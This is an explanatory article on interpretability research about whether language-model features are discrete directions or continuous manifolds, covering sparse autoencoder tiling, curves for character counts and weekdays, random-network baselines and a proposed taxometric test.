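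The loss determines which description SAE training favors. If each active direction adds 0.05 to the loss, the exact code has a loss of 0.10 per point. Representing each point with one of seven directions gives a higher loss, 0.114, but using one of 14 gives 0.067 and one of 28 gives 0.054. The exact code therefore has the lower loss only when the dictionary is small.

A penalty on the sum of the strengths has a similar effect. In an exact code that uses the two nearest directions, the strengths add up to 1.27 on average with four directions, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The additional directions lower the loss here without improving accuracy.

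### Does a larger dictionary find more features?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on this kind of circle, with a penalty on the sum of the latents' activation strengths. The loss fell gradually as they added latents and stopped improving only after there were dozens. As the dictionary grew, each latent was active on a shorter arc, a pattern researchers call tiling.

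Michaud and colleagues worried that tiling could waste most of a large dictionary. In their model, each additional latent in an SAE goes to the feature where it lowers the loss most. If every feature is a single on-or-off direction, one latent is enough for each, and an SAE with N latents finds the N most common features. But if some features are manifolds, another latent on a common manifold may lower the loss more than a first latent for a rare feature.

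The outcome depends on two exponents, α and β. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the dictionary size. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to that manifold.

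Michaud and colleagues' experiments provide the best argument against this worry. Every point on the circle is the same distance from the center. When they let that distance vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the model could represent a feature more or less strongly, the SAEs stopped tiling. The improvement from adding latents leveled off at about two per dimension, which for a circle is the four-direction code.

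A likely reason is that the encoder has to subtract a threshold for a latent to respond only to a short arc. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent is active within 26 degrees of its direction when the point is at distance 1 from the origin, and within 63 degrees at distance 2. At distance 0.5 it is never active. The four-direction code needs no threshold, so it works equally well at every distance.

It is unclear which case applies to real SAEs. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly activation frequencies decline from the most common latents to the less common ones in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The slopes were between −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. That would be far above the β of roughly 0.05 they measured on spheres of six to eight dimensions at a fixed distance.

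However, their model defines the slope as −(1 + α), so the same measurements give an α between −0.43 and −0.26, which would put these SAEs in the harmless range. Both readings are uncertain, because tiling would itself change how often each latent is active.

They also checked whether SAE latents crowd together. In a Gemma 2 SAE, few latents had a neighbor with a similarity close to 1. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbor with a similarity above .97, but in the SAE they examined more closely, all of those neighbors were permanently inactive. This is good evidence against extreme tiling but provides little evidence about moderate tiling. A circle needs about 26 evenly spaced directions before neighbors reach a similarity of .97, and with ten directions the similarity is .81. SAEs trained on InceptionV1, an image recognition network, did have many near-identical neighbors,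 though some of these may be duplicates.

### Curves in Llama and how SAEs divide them

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for manifolds directly in Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, an age, a color or a day of the week, and collected the activation vectors from layer 19. The vectors for each quantity lay along a curve or surface, with similar values next to each other.

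The curves also affected the model's behavior. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the activation vector step by step from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly. There is no day between Wednesday and Thursday, so the model can respond continuously to a concept with separate values.

They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a curve:

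- **Capture:** a small fixed group of latents, no more than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, reconstructs every point on it. The four-direction code for the circle comes close to this.
- **Shattering:** different latents cover different stretches, with almost no overlap, as when 28 directions take turns.
- **Dilution:** many latents are active in overlapping combinations, and no small group reconstructs the whole curve.

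The first test of these ideas used artificial data, with 48 known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space and a TopK SAE with 512 latents. The SAE captured the manifolds best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with many more, they became diluted. How an SAE represents a manifold therefore depends partly on how many active latents the researcher allows.

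For Llama, they trained five types of SAE with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and analyzed those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activation vectors. For each concept, they added the best latents one at a time and measured how much of the curve the group could reconstruct. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied, so they concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds instead of capturing them.

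Individual latents behaved like local detectors. For the days of the week, different latents responded most strongly to different days. The pattern for the years was less tidy. Most SAEs had some latents for the decade and others that were active on years ending in the same digit. Someone looking at a single latent of the second kind would take it for a digit detector, and would need to look at the group to see that the SAE was representing a position in time.

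These results show that a trained SAE can turn a continuous structure into a list of apparently separate features, but not how common this is. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts they expected to vary continuously and wrote sentences to vary them. That choice affects what they found, much as the choice of disorders affects the average result in taxometric research. They also caution that calling these structures "manifolds" is partly a convention, since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. Their paper and Michaud and colleagues' study both come largely from Goodfire, an interpretability company, so they are not fully independent.

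### How Claude tracks the length of a line

The most detailed case comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although its input is tokens of varying length, with no image of the page.

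One crosscoder, a close relative of the SAE, had a dictionary of ten million entries, ten of which tracked the character count. One was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, the next at 45 to 65, and later entries covered wider ranges. For most character counts, two of the ten were active.

The pattern suggested that the counts lie along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions contained 95% of the variance among the averages. In those dimensions, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix. The ten entries alone closely reproduced this curve, with slight kinks near each entry's direction.

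Replacing only this six-dimensional part of the activation vector with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing this part substantially increased the model's errors only where the next token was a line break. The curve is therefore part of how the model does the task.

A linear regression alone would have missed the curve. It predicted the character count from the activation vector with an R² of .985, but a fit that high can come from a helix as well as from a single direction. A helix advances steadily along its axis, so position along the axis predicts position on the curve almost perfectly. A single factor in factor analysis is likewise compatible with more than one structure.

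Gurnee and colleagues explain why one direction would not be enough to represent a character count. If each additional character moved the vector a fixed distance along a line, the vector for 150 characters would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for one. Shorter steps would make neighboring counts hard to tell apart. A curve that bends through several dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and the counts distinguishable.

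The curve also helps the model detect that a line is nearly full. Parts of the network called attention heads rotate the character-count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the match strongest when only a few characters remain. With a single direction, the product of the character count and the line width would keep growing instead of peaking at that point.

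Dictionaries of three different sizes divided the character count in very similar ways. This qualifies the lesson of the circle, because a larger dictionary did not keep cutting the curve into finer pieces. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line provides a fixed point from which the pieces develop, which a circle lacks. They did find some further splitting, in three entries that all covered about 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to the width of the line.

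T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of this work on models that anyone can download, using text wrapped at 150 characters. In Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, a linear regression predicted the position in the line with an R² of .79 to .87, and the average vectors again formed smooth curves. In the Llama and Gemma SAEs, the 20 latents that varied most with position peaked at positions spread across almost the whole line.

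The details differed, with three dimensions containing 94% to 97% of the variance in these models and the signal strongest in layers 5 to 11 rather than in the first two. GPT-2, an older model that placed line breaks correctly less than 20% of the time, had a much weaker signal. T-Tech did not intervene on the activations, so its results are evidence for the shape of the representation but not for its role in the task.

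### A model that uses one direction of a curve

A model may use only part of a curve in its activations. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two numbers was larger. The activation vectors for the numbers lay along a curve, as in earlier studies, but the model's answer depended largely on a single direction within it.

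To show this, they ran the model on two prompts and copied part of the activations from the first run into the second. For example, the first prompt might contain 60 and 10, and the second 3 and 10. After a successful copy, the model outputs 3 for the second prompt, because the copied activations make it treat the first number as the larger one. Copying only the part of the activation vector along one direction was enough to change the model's answers significantly.

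An attention head then copies the first number to the position of the second and places it along a different direction, almost perpendicular to the second number's. The two directions define a plane, in which a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. Moving the activations within this plane changed the model's answer as predicted.

The model represents the size of a number by degree, and to compare numbers it uses one direction per number. Hindupur and colleagues limit the claim to comparison and expect that other tasks, such as addition, may use the curve. They tested only two-digit numbers with different first digits.

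Their result conflicts less with Anthropic's than the two titles suggest. A model needs only a straight boundary to decide which of two numbers is larger. Detecting that a character count is just below the line width requires a response that peaks at a near match, which a single direction cannot provide. At the last step of the line-breaking task, where Claude compares the remaining space with the length of the next word, Gurnee and colleagues also found two nearly perpendicular sets of directions and a straight boundary. The same model can therefore use curves for one step and straight directions for another.

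### Whether tiles are good enough

SAEs could still be useful if many of their latents are pieces of manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must have preserved their geometry. Splitting a manifold across separate latents does not invalidate the SAE, though it may make the geometry harder to see.

Gurnee and colleagues go further and treat the two descriptions as equivalent. The strengths of ten entries determine the character count, and so does a position on one curve. But the description in entries gives a reader more to follow, because comparing character count and line width takes a large table of interactions between pairs of entries, rather than one rotation of a curve. They call this extra effort a "complexity tax", but regard any true and understandable description as a real achievement.

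The list of entries also led the researchers to the curve. They had first trained regressions for quantities they guessed the model might track, and had made little progress. From the dictionary, they learned that the model represents the current character count separately from the line width, and where to look for each. They could describe the curve only because character count is easy to measure. For a concept that nobody knows how to measure on a scale, a list of separate entries may be the best description available.

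Peng and colleagues argue more generally that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts researchers had not thought of, such as what makes readers click on a headline, and less useful when the concept is known in advance. In a comparison on 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. In another comparison, asking the model to mention a concept worked better than increasing the strength of an SAE latent. According to Peng and colleagues, results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority.

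SAE latents have also worked for known concepts. For example, He et al. used them to make Qwen3 models refuse requests. But practical success is weak evidence that features are separate directions. A latent that is active for spring can help find texts about spring without marking a real boundary, just as a cut-off score on a continuum can be useful without marking one.

The format matters more when researchers try to change a model's behavior. On the circle, adding one unit of north to a point due east moves it to the northeast, but also leaves it 1.41 units from the center instead of 1, so it is off the circle. Staying on the circle requires reducing east at the same time. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering a model through a single latent often fails. They also think manifolds may explain why SAEs trained on the same activations can return different dictionaries,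 like the rotated directions on the circle.

Larger dictionaries may not help either. In He and colleagues' tests on the outputs of attention layers, SAEs with 65,000 directions preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. The researchers suggest that the larger dictionaries had split stable features into finer, less consistent ones, but they did not test this explanation.

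### Groups of latents and blocks of directions

One remedy is to keep the SAE and look for groups of latents that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of finding such groups, using the three best latents each for colors, days and temperature. Similarity of direction did not identify the groups well, because two latents that cover distant parts of a curve may point in different directions. Patterns of activity worked better, since latents on the same manifold tend either to be active together or to exclude one another.

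The method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias when applied to a whole SAE. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which encodes how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

Another remedy is to replace the dictionary's single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on together, as Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) do in *Structuring Sparsity*. The sparsity rule limits how many blocks are active but not the strengths within an active block. The method separates which concept is present from where on its manifold the activation lies, whereas an SAE mixes the two. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a whole color circle that can switch on as one entry.

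Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other shapes. Their blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The test favors blocks because the data came from the model the method assumes, just as the simulated questionnaires favored DIMCAT.

The evidence from real networks is therefore more informative. On DINOv3, an image model, blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, even after counting the length of the description itself. The concepts the blocks recovered typically had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, well-known neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle all read from one continuous manifold. Both are vision models, however, and images may contain more smoothly varying quantities than text does.

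Using blocks also involves an assumption, because the researcher sets their number and maximum size, and the method returns that many blocks whatever the data are. Fel and colleagues partly address this by measuring how many dimensions each concept uses within its block, which can reveal that a concept has only one direction. But *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) notes that training may not put a whole concept in one block even when it would fit. A large manifold can still be split, across several blocks instead of several directions.

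## Testing whether a model's feature is discrete or continuous

A test of whether a feature is discrete or continuous must be able to support either conclusion, unlike dictionary learning. A few studies of language models come close to such a test, and taxometrics suggests another way to build one.

### When several dimensions make up one feature

The closest existing test checks whether a feature that occupies several dimensions is really one feature or a combination of simpler ones. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into simpler parts. The parts may be statistically independent, like the latitude and longitude of a place, or they may never occur together, as when each dog breed has its own direction and a token about a poodle has no beagle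 component. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible.

Real activations rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come by calculating two indices for the activations in one plane at a time.

To compute the separability index, the researchers rotate the plane through 1,000 angles and, at each one, estimate the mutual information between the two coordinates, which is how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The index is the lowest of these estimates. An index of zero means that the coordinates are independent at some angle, so the feature is reducible.

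The mixture index tests for parts that do not occur together. The researchers lay a narrow straight band across the plane and search for the position where it contains the largest share of the points. If two equally common features never occur together, a band along one of them contains at least half of the points. A high index therefore suggests that the feature is reducible.

Neither index measures continuity. An evenly filled circle has a separability index of about 2.5 bits, and its best band contains 22% of the points. Seven points at the corners of a regular heptagon have a separability index of about 2.0 bits, and their best band contains two of the seven points, or 29%. The scores are similar even though only the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not require continuity, a requirement that would only lower the mixture index further.

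### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping SAE latents with similar directions. They then reconstructed the activation vectors from one group at a time and examined the resulting planes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Out of 1,000 groups, days ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th on a combination of the two indices. Months fell to 105th when the indices were combined differently, so the ranking is only a rough guide. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, an open language model.

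This search is more likely to find features that an SAE has divided among many similar directions. If an SAE represents a circle with four perpendicular directions, grouping by similarity will not bring them together. The weekday circle varied in radius, and in Michaud and colleagues' simulations, SAEs stopped dividing circles finely when the radius varied. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had not found more multi-dimensional features, and this bias could be part of the reason.

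They next tested whether models use the circles. They gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of day and interval, and 144 similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it has the circles too, so finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

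In Llama and Mistral, the researchers moved the representation of the starting day or month to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day or month. Moving the representation to points inside and outside the circle suggested that Mistral uses the angle around the circle's center to determine the day.

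Engels and colleagues also looked for activations that fell between the days. With ordinary prompts, the activations clustered at seven points, with nothing in between. When the text said "very early" or "very late" on a given day, Mistral's activations shifted toward the previous or the next day. They took this shift as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

### Seven states or a ring

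Later work has confirmed that the days and months are arranged in order, but disputes the shape of the arrangement and whether it is continuous. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots the Mistral activations in three dimensions instead of two, and shows that the circles also bend through the third dimension. The paper suggests that the extra bends are useful because they let the next layer calculate more functions of the same quantity with weighted sums.

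Modell and colleagues also measured how well positions along GPT-2's curve for the years matched the calendar. The rank correlations were .97 and over .99, depending on the formula. This is strong evidence that the years are in order along the curve, but not that the curve is continuous, because 100 separate points in the right order would give the same result.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, concluded that Llama 3.1-8B represents the weekdays as seven discrete states arranged in a circle. To test for continuity, they fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved the activation around it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days.

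They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Earlier work suggests that networks are less sensitive to small changes around activations that normally occur. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the low regions extended inward and outward from the ring like spokes. The pattern weakened but remained when they ignored the model's scores for the day names, so those scores alone do not explain it.

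The "very early" and "very late" shifts are real but small. Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock times with each day. Evenly spaced days are 51.4 degrees apart, so if the ring represented time of day, midnight would be about 26 degrees from noon. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When they moved the activation halfway to the next day, the hour the model predicted for an event barely changed. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents time of day mostly outside the weekday ring.

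In a sample of 49,678 web excerpts ending in the name of a day, the activations again formed seven clusters with gaps between them.

This finding seems to conflict with that of Bhalla and colleagues, who saw Llama's next-word probabilities change smoothly between Wednesday and Thursday. The choice of layer may explain the difference, because Bhalla and colleagues examined layer 19, and Gupta and colleagues also saw a smoother response when they moved the activation at layer 28. Near the output, a smooth response is weak evidence for a continuous concept, because a blend of two discrete answers also gives gradually changing probabilities.

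The finding shows that a smooth curve fitted through average activations is no evidence that the model uses the points between those averages. It applies to weekdays, which are already separate values, so it does not show that temperatures or character counts are discrete.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Taxometric researchers compare their results with simulated data of known structure. The closest common practice in work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is to repeat an analysis on an untrained network.

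In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. They had a language model describe each SAE latent, then measured how well a model could use the description to recognize the tokens that activated the latent. For the largest model, the accuracy curves for the trained and random networks overlapped. Accuracy was near chance only when each occurrence of a token received new random numbers as input.

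Random networks probably score well because the text itself is structured. If a network gives every occurrence of "Tuesday" the same starting vector, an SAE can find a "Tuesday" latent even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The usual score does not reflect this difference. However, earlier studies of one-layer models and chess-playing models did find better results for trained networks.

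Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the SAE instead. Their best baseline required each dictionary direction to stay close to its random starting point. It scored .87 for interpretability (ordinary SAEs scored .90), .69 for identifying known concepts (ordinary SAEs, .72) and .73 for editing facts (ordinary SAEs, .72).

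These directions were only partly random. Training could turn each one by up to 37 degrees, since it had to keep a cosine similarity of at least .8 with its starting point. After a 37-degree turn, the learned part of a direction with length 1 has a length of 0.6. Completely frozen directions did worse. They explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the partly frozen version and 85% for an ordinary SAE, and their editing scores were .57 to .62. Training therefore improves the dictionary, but high scores are weak evidence that the dictionary contains the network's own features.

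Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known on-or-off features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

Testing whether a feature is discrete or continuous requires two sets of artificial activations, one discrete and one continuous, that otherwise resemble the real ones. None of the controls above does this, because comparing with a random network only shows what training adds, and the artificial features were all discrete.

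### The taxometric steps for a network

A search limited to the preprint server arXiv found no study that applied taxometric procedures to a network's activations. The closest was *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), which borrowed other methods from psychology. It found that six language models' representations of numbers are warped where the number of digits changes, as between 99 and 100, even in models that could not report the category. Such a warp may be a stretched part of a continuum rather than a gap between two groups.

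The method below therefore applies taxometric analysis to models by analogy, and nobody appears to have tried it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents anger in a message as either present or absent, or as a matter of degree.

| Step in taxometrics | Counterpart in a network | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture a taxon | Messages that the model represents as angry | The procedures allow only two groups |
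| Sample people | Sample tokens or prompts | Tokens from one text are not independent |
| Choose indicators | Take several separate readings of anger | The readings may share the same errors |
| Assign people provisionally | Have people label the messages | The labels assume two groups |
| Simulate comparison data | Create artificial readings with the same distributions and correlations | The models may omit the true structure |
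| Calculate the comparison curve fit index (CCFI) | Use the same formula | Accuracy figures from questionnaires may not apply |

Sample size is the easiest requirement to meet. With 60 people in each window, each point on the MAXCOV curve for the matched continuum had a standard error of about 0.20. With 10,000 independent tokens per window, the standard error would be about 0.016, so a peak would be easy to distinguish from a flat line.

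Tokens from the same text share a subject and a tone, so they aren't independent. Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 tokens from each of 100 texts, and any two tokens from the same text correlate at .10 on some measurement. The 100,000 tokens then estimate the average of that measurement only about as precisely as 990 independent tokens would. Taking one token from each text avoids this problem.

Good indicators are harder to find. Readings from neighboring layers share much of their error, because each layer mostly passes on what it received and adds a small change. If the error in one reading has a variance of 1, and the next layer adds independent error with a variance of 0.25, the two readings correlate at .89 within each group, above the usual limit of .30. Readings from different parts of the message, or from probes trained on different sets of examples, would probably share fewer errors,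 but the researcher would still need to check the correlations.

Readings from several separately trained models might also share less error. But if they showed two groups, the grouping could come from the messages rather than from any one model's representation of them.

For the comparison data, the researcher could simulate the readings instead of whole activation vectors, using Ruscio and Wang's software or something like it. Normally distributed activations with the right covariances would not be enough, because they would lack the skew that can look like a small taxon. The researcher should also begin with known cases, as Meehl did with biological sex. For example, the analysis should classify whether a message is in Arabic or English as taxonic and the temperature mentioned in a weather report as dimensional.

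### SAE latents that exclude one another

The sparsity penalty makes SAE latents unsuitable as indicators. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents dividing up one concept tend not to be active together, so these latents are not independent within each group.

Suppose anger is a perfect taxon that is present in half of the messages. An SAE divides it equally among three latents, such as one each for insults, complaints and threats. Exactly one of these latents is active in each angry message, with a strength of 1, and none is active in the other messages. Each latent is a valid sign of anger because it is active only in angry messages.

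Meehl's covariance formula gives any two latents a total covariance of −.028, even though both indicate the same taxon. The group means differ by 1/3 on each latent, so mixing the groups contributes .5 × .5 × 1/3 × 1/3 = .028. Two latents are never active together within the angry messages, so their covariance there is 0 − 1/3 × 1/3 = −.111. Half of the messages are angry, so this contributes −.056.

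MAXCOV fails as well. When the input latent is active, the other two are always zero, so their covariance is 0, and when it is inactive, their covariance is −.04. Because there is no positive peak, a researcher could wrongly conclude that anger is not a taxon. Adding the three latents together solves this problem because their sum separates the groups perfectly, but it leaves only one indicator, so the others would have to come from elsewhere.

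### Thresholds and selected prompts

SAE latents can also produce the opposite error, because their thresholds create groups. In the earlier example of a normally distributed value with a threshold of 2 standard deviations, the nonzero values would look like a taxon with a base rate of 2.3%. If the data are split into fifty separate windows of 2% each, all the nonzero values fall into the top two, so such a latent is also almost useless as an input indicator.

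Active latents often have values well above their thresholds, which might look like a real gap. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents at layer 31 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The median active value was 1.67 times the latent's threshold, and only 11.6% of active values were within 10% of it. The paper concludes that active latents are genuinely engaged.

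These figures are evidence against a normal distribution with a threshold at 2 standard deviations, where 39% of active values would be within 10% of the threshold. But a single group could also produce them. If the density of values above the threshold fell off exponentially, with the same median of 1.67, about 9.8% would be within 10% of the threshold. The real latents have slightly more values near the threshold than that.

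Researchers can avoid the threshold by recording the encoder's values before it sets any to zero, an option psychologists don't have with yes-or-no answers.

The choice of prompts can create a gap too. Researchers often look for a concept by comparing two sets of prompts, such as furious messages and calm ones. This compound sample lacks mild cases, so a continuum of anger could look like two groups. A probe trained to separate the two sets makes this worse, because it is fitted to whatever distinguishes the extremes. As in clinical studies, the remedy is to include irritated and mildly annoyed messages, or to sample messages as they naturally occur.

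### Circles that look like taxa

Taxometric procedures compare two groups with one or more continua, so they have no category for a circle. They can even mistake one for a taxon. Suppose a model represents the time of year as evenly spread points on a circle of radius 1, and three indicators measure position along directions at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. If x is the reading at 0 degrees, each value of x occurs at two places on the circle, one on either side of that direction. The covariance of the other two readings is then:

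cov(y, z) = (1 − x²) × sin 40° × sin 80°

This value is 0.63 in the middle of the curve and falls to 0 at both ends. The peak looks just like the one two equal-sized groups would produce, although the circle contains no groups.

Using the reading at 80 degrees as the input gives the same peak. When the middle reading is the input, the other two directions are on opposite sides of it, and the curve becomes a trough that reaches −0.41. Researchers usually average the three curves, which leaves a peak of 0.28. The trough is a useful warning sign, but researchers will see it only if they look at each curve separately.

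Circular features also need their own comparison data. Seven equally common points, evenly spaced on a circle, have exactly the same covariance matrix as points spread uniformly around the whole circle, so, as with the matched samples, no analysis of the covariances alone can distinguish the two.

A better statistic is the share of activations that are far from every day of the week. If the days are evenly spaced and activations fill the ring evenly, 42% will be more than 15 degrees from the nearest day. If the activations form seven clusters, one around each day, with an angular standard deviation of 5 degrees, only 0.3% will be. A researcher could simulate both structures with as much noise as the real activations have and check which simulated share is closer to the real one, as the CCFI does for curves. The sample should include texts that might fall between the days, such as texts about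 late evenings or uncertain dates, because a list of seven day names can produce only seven clusters.
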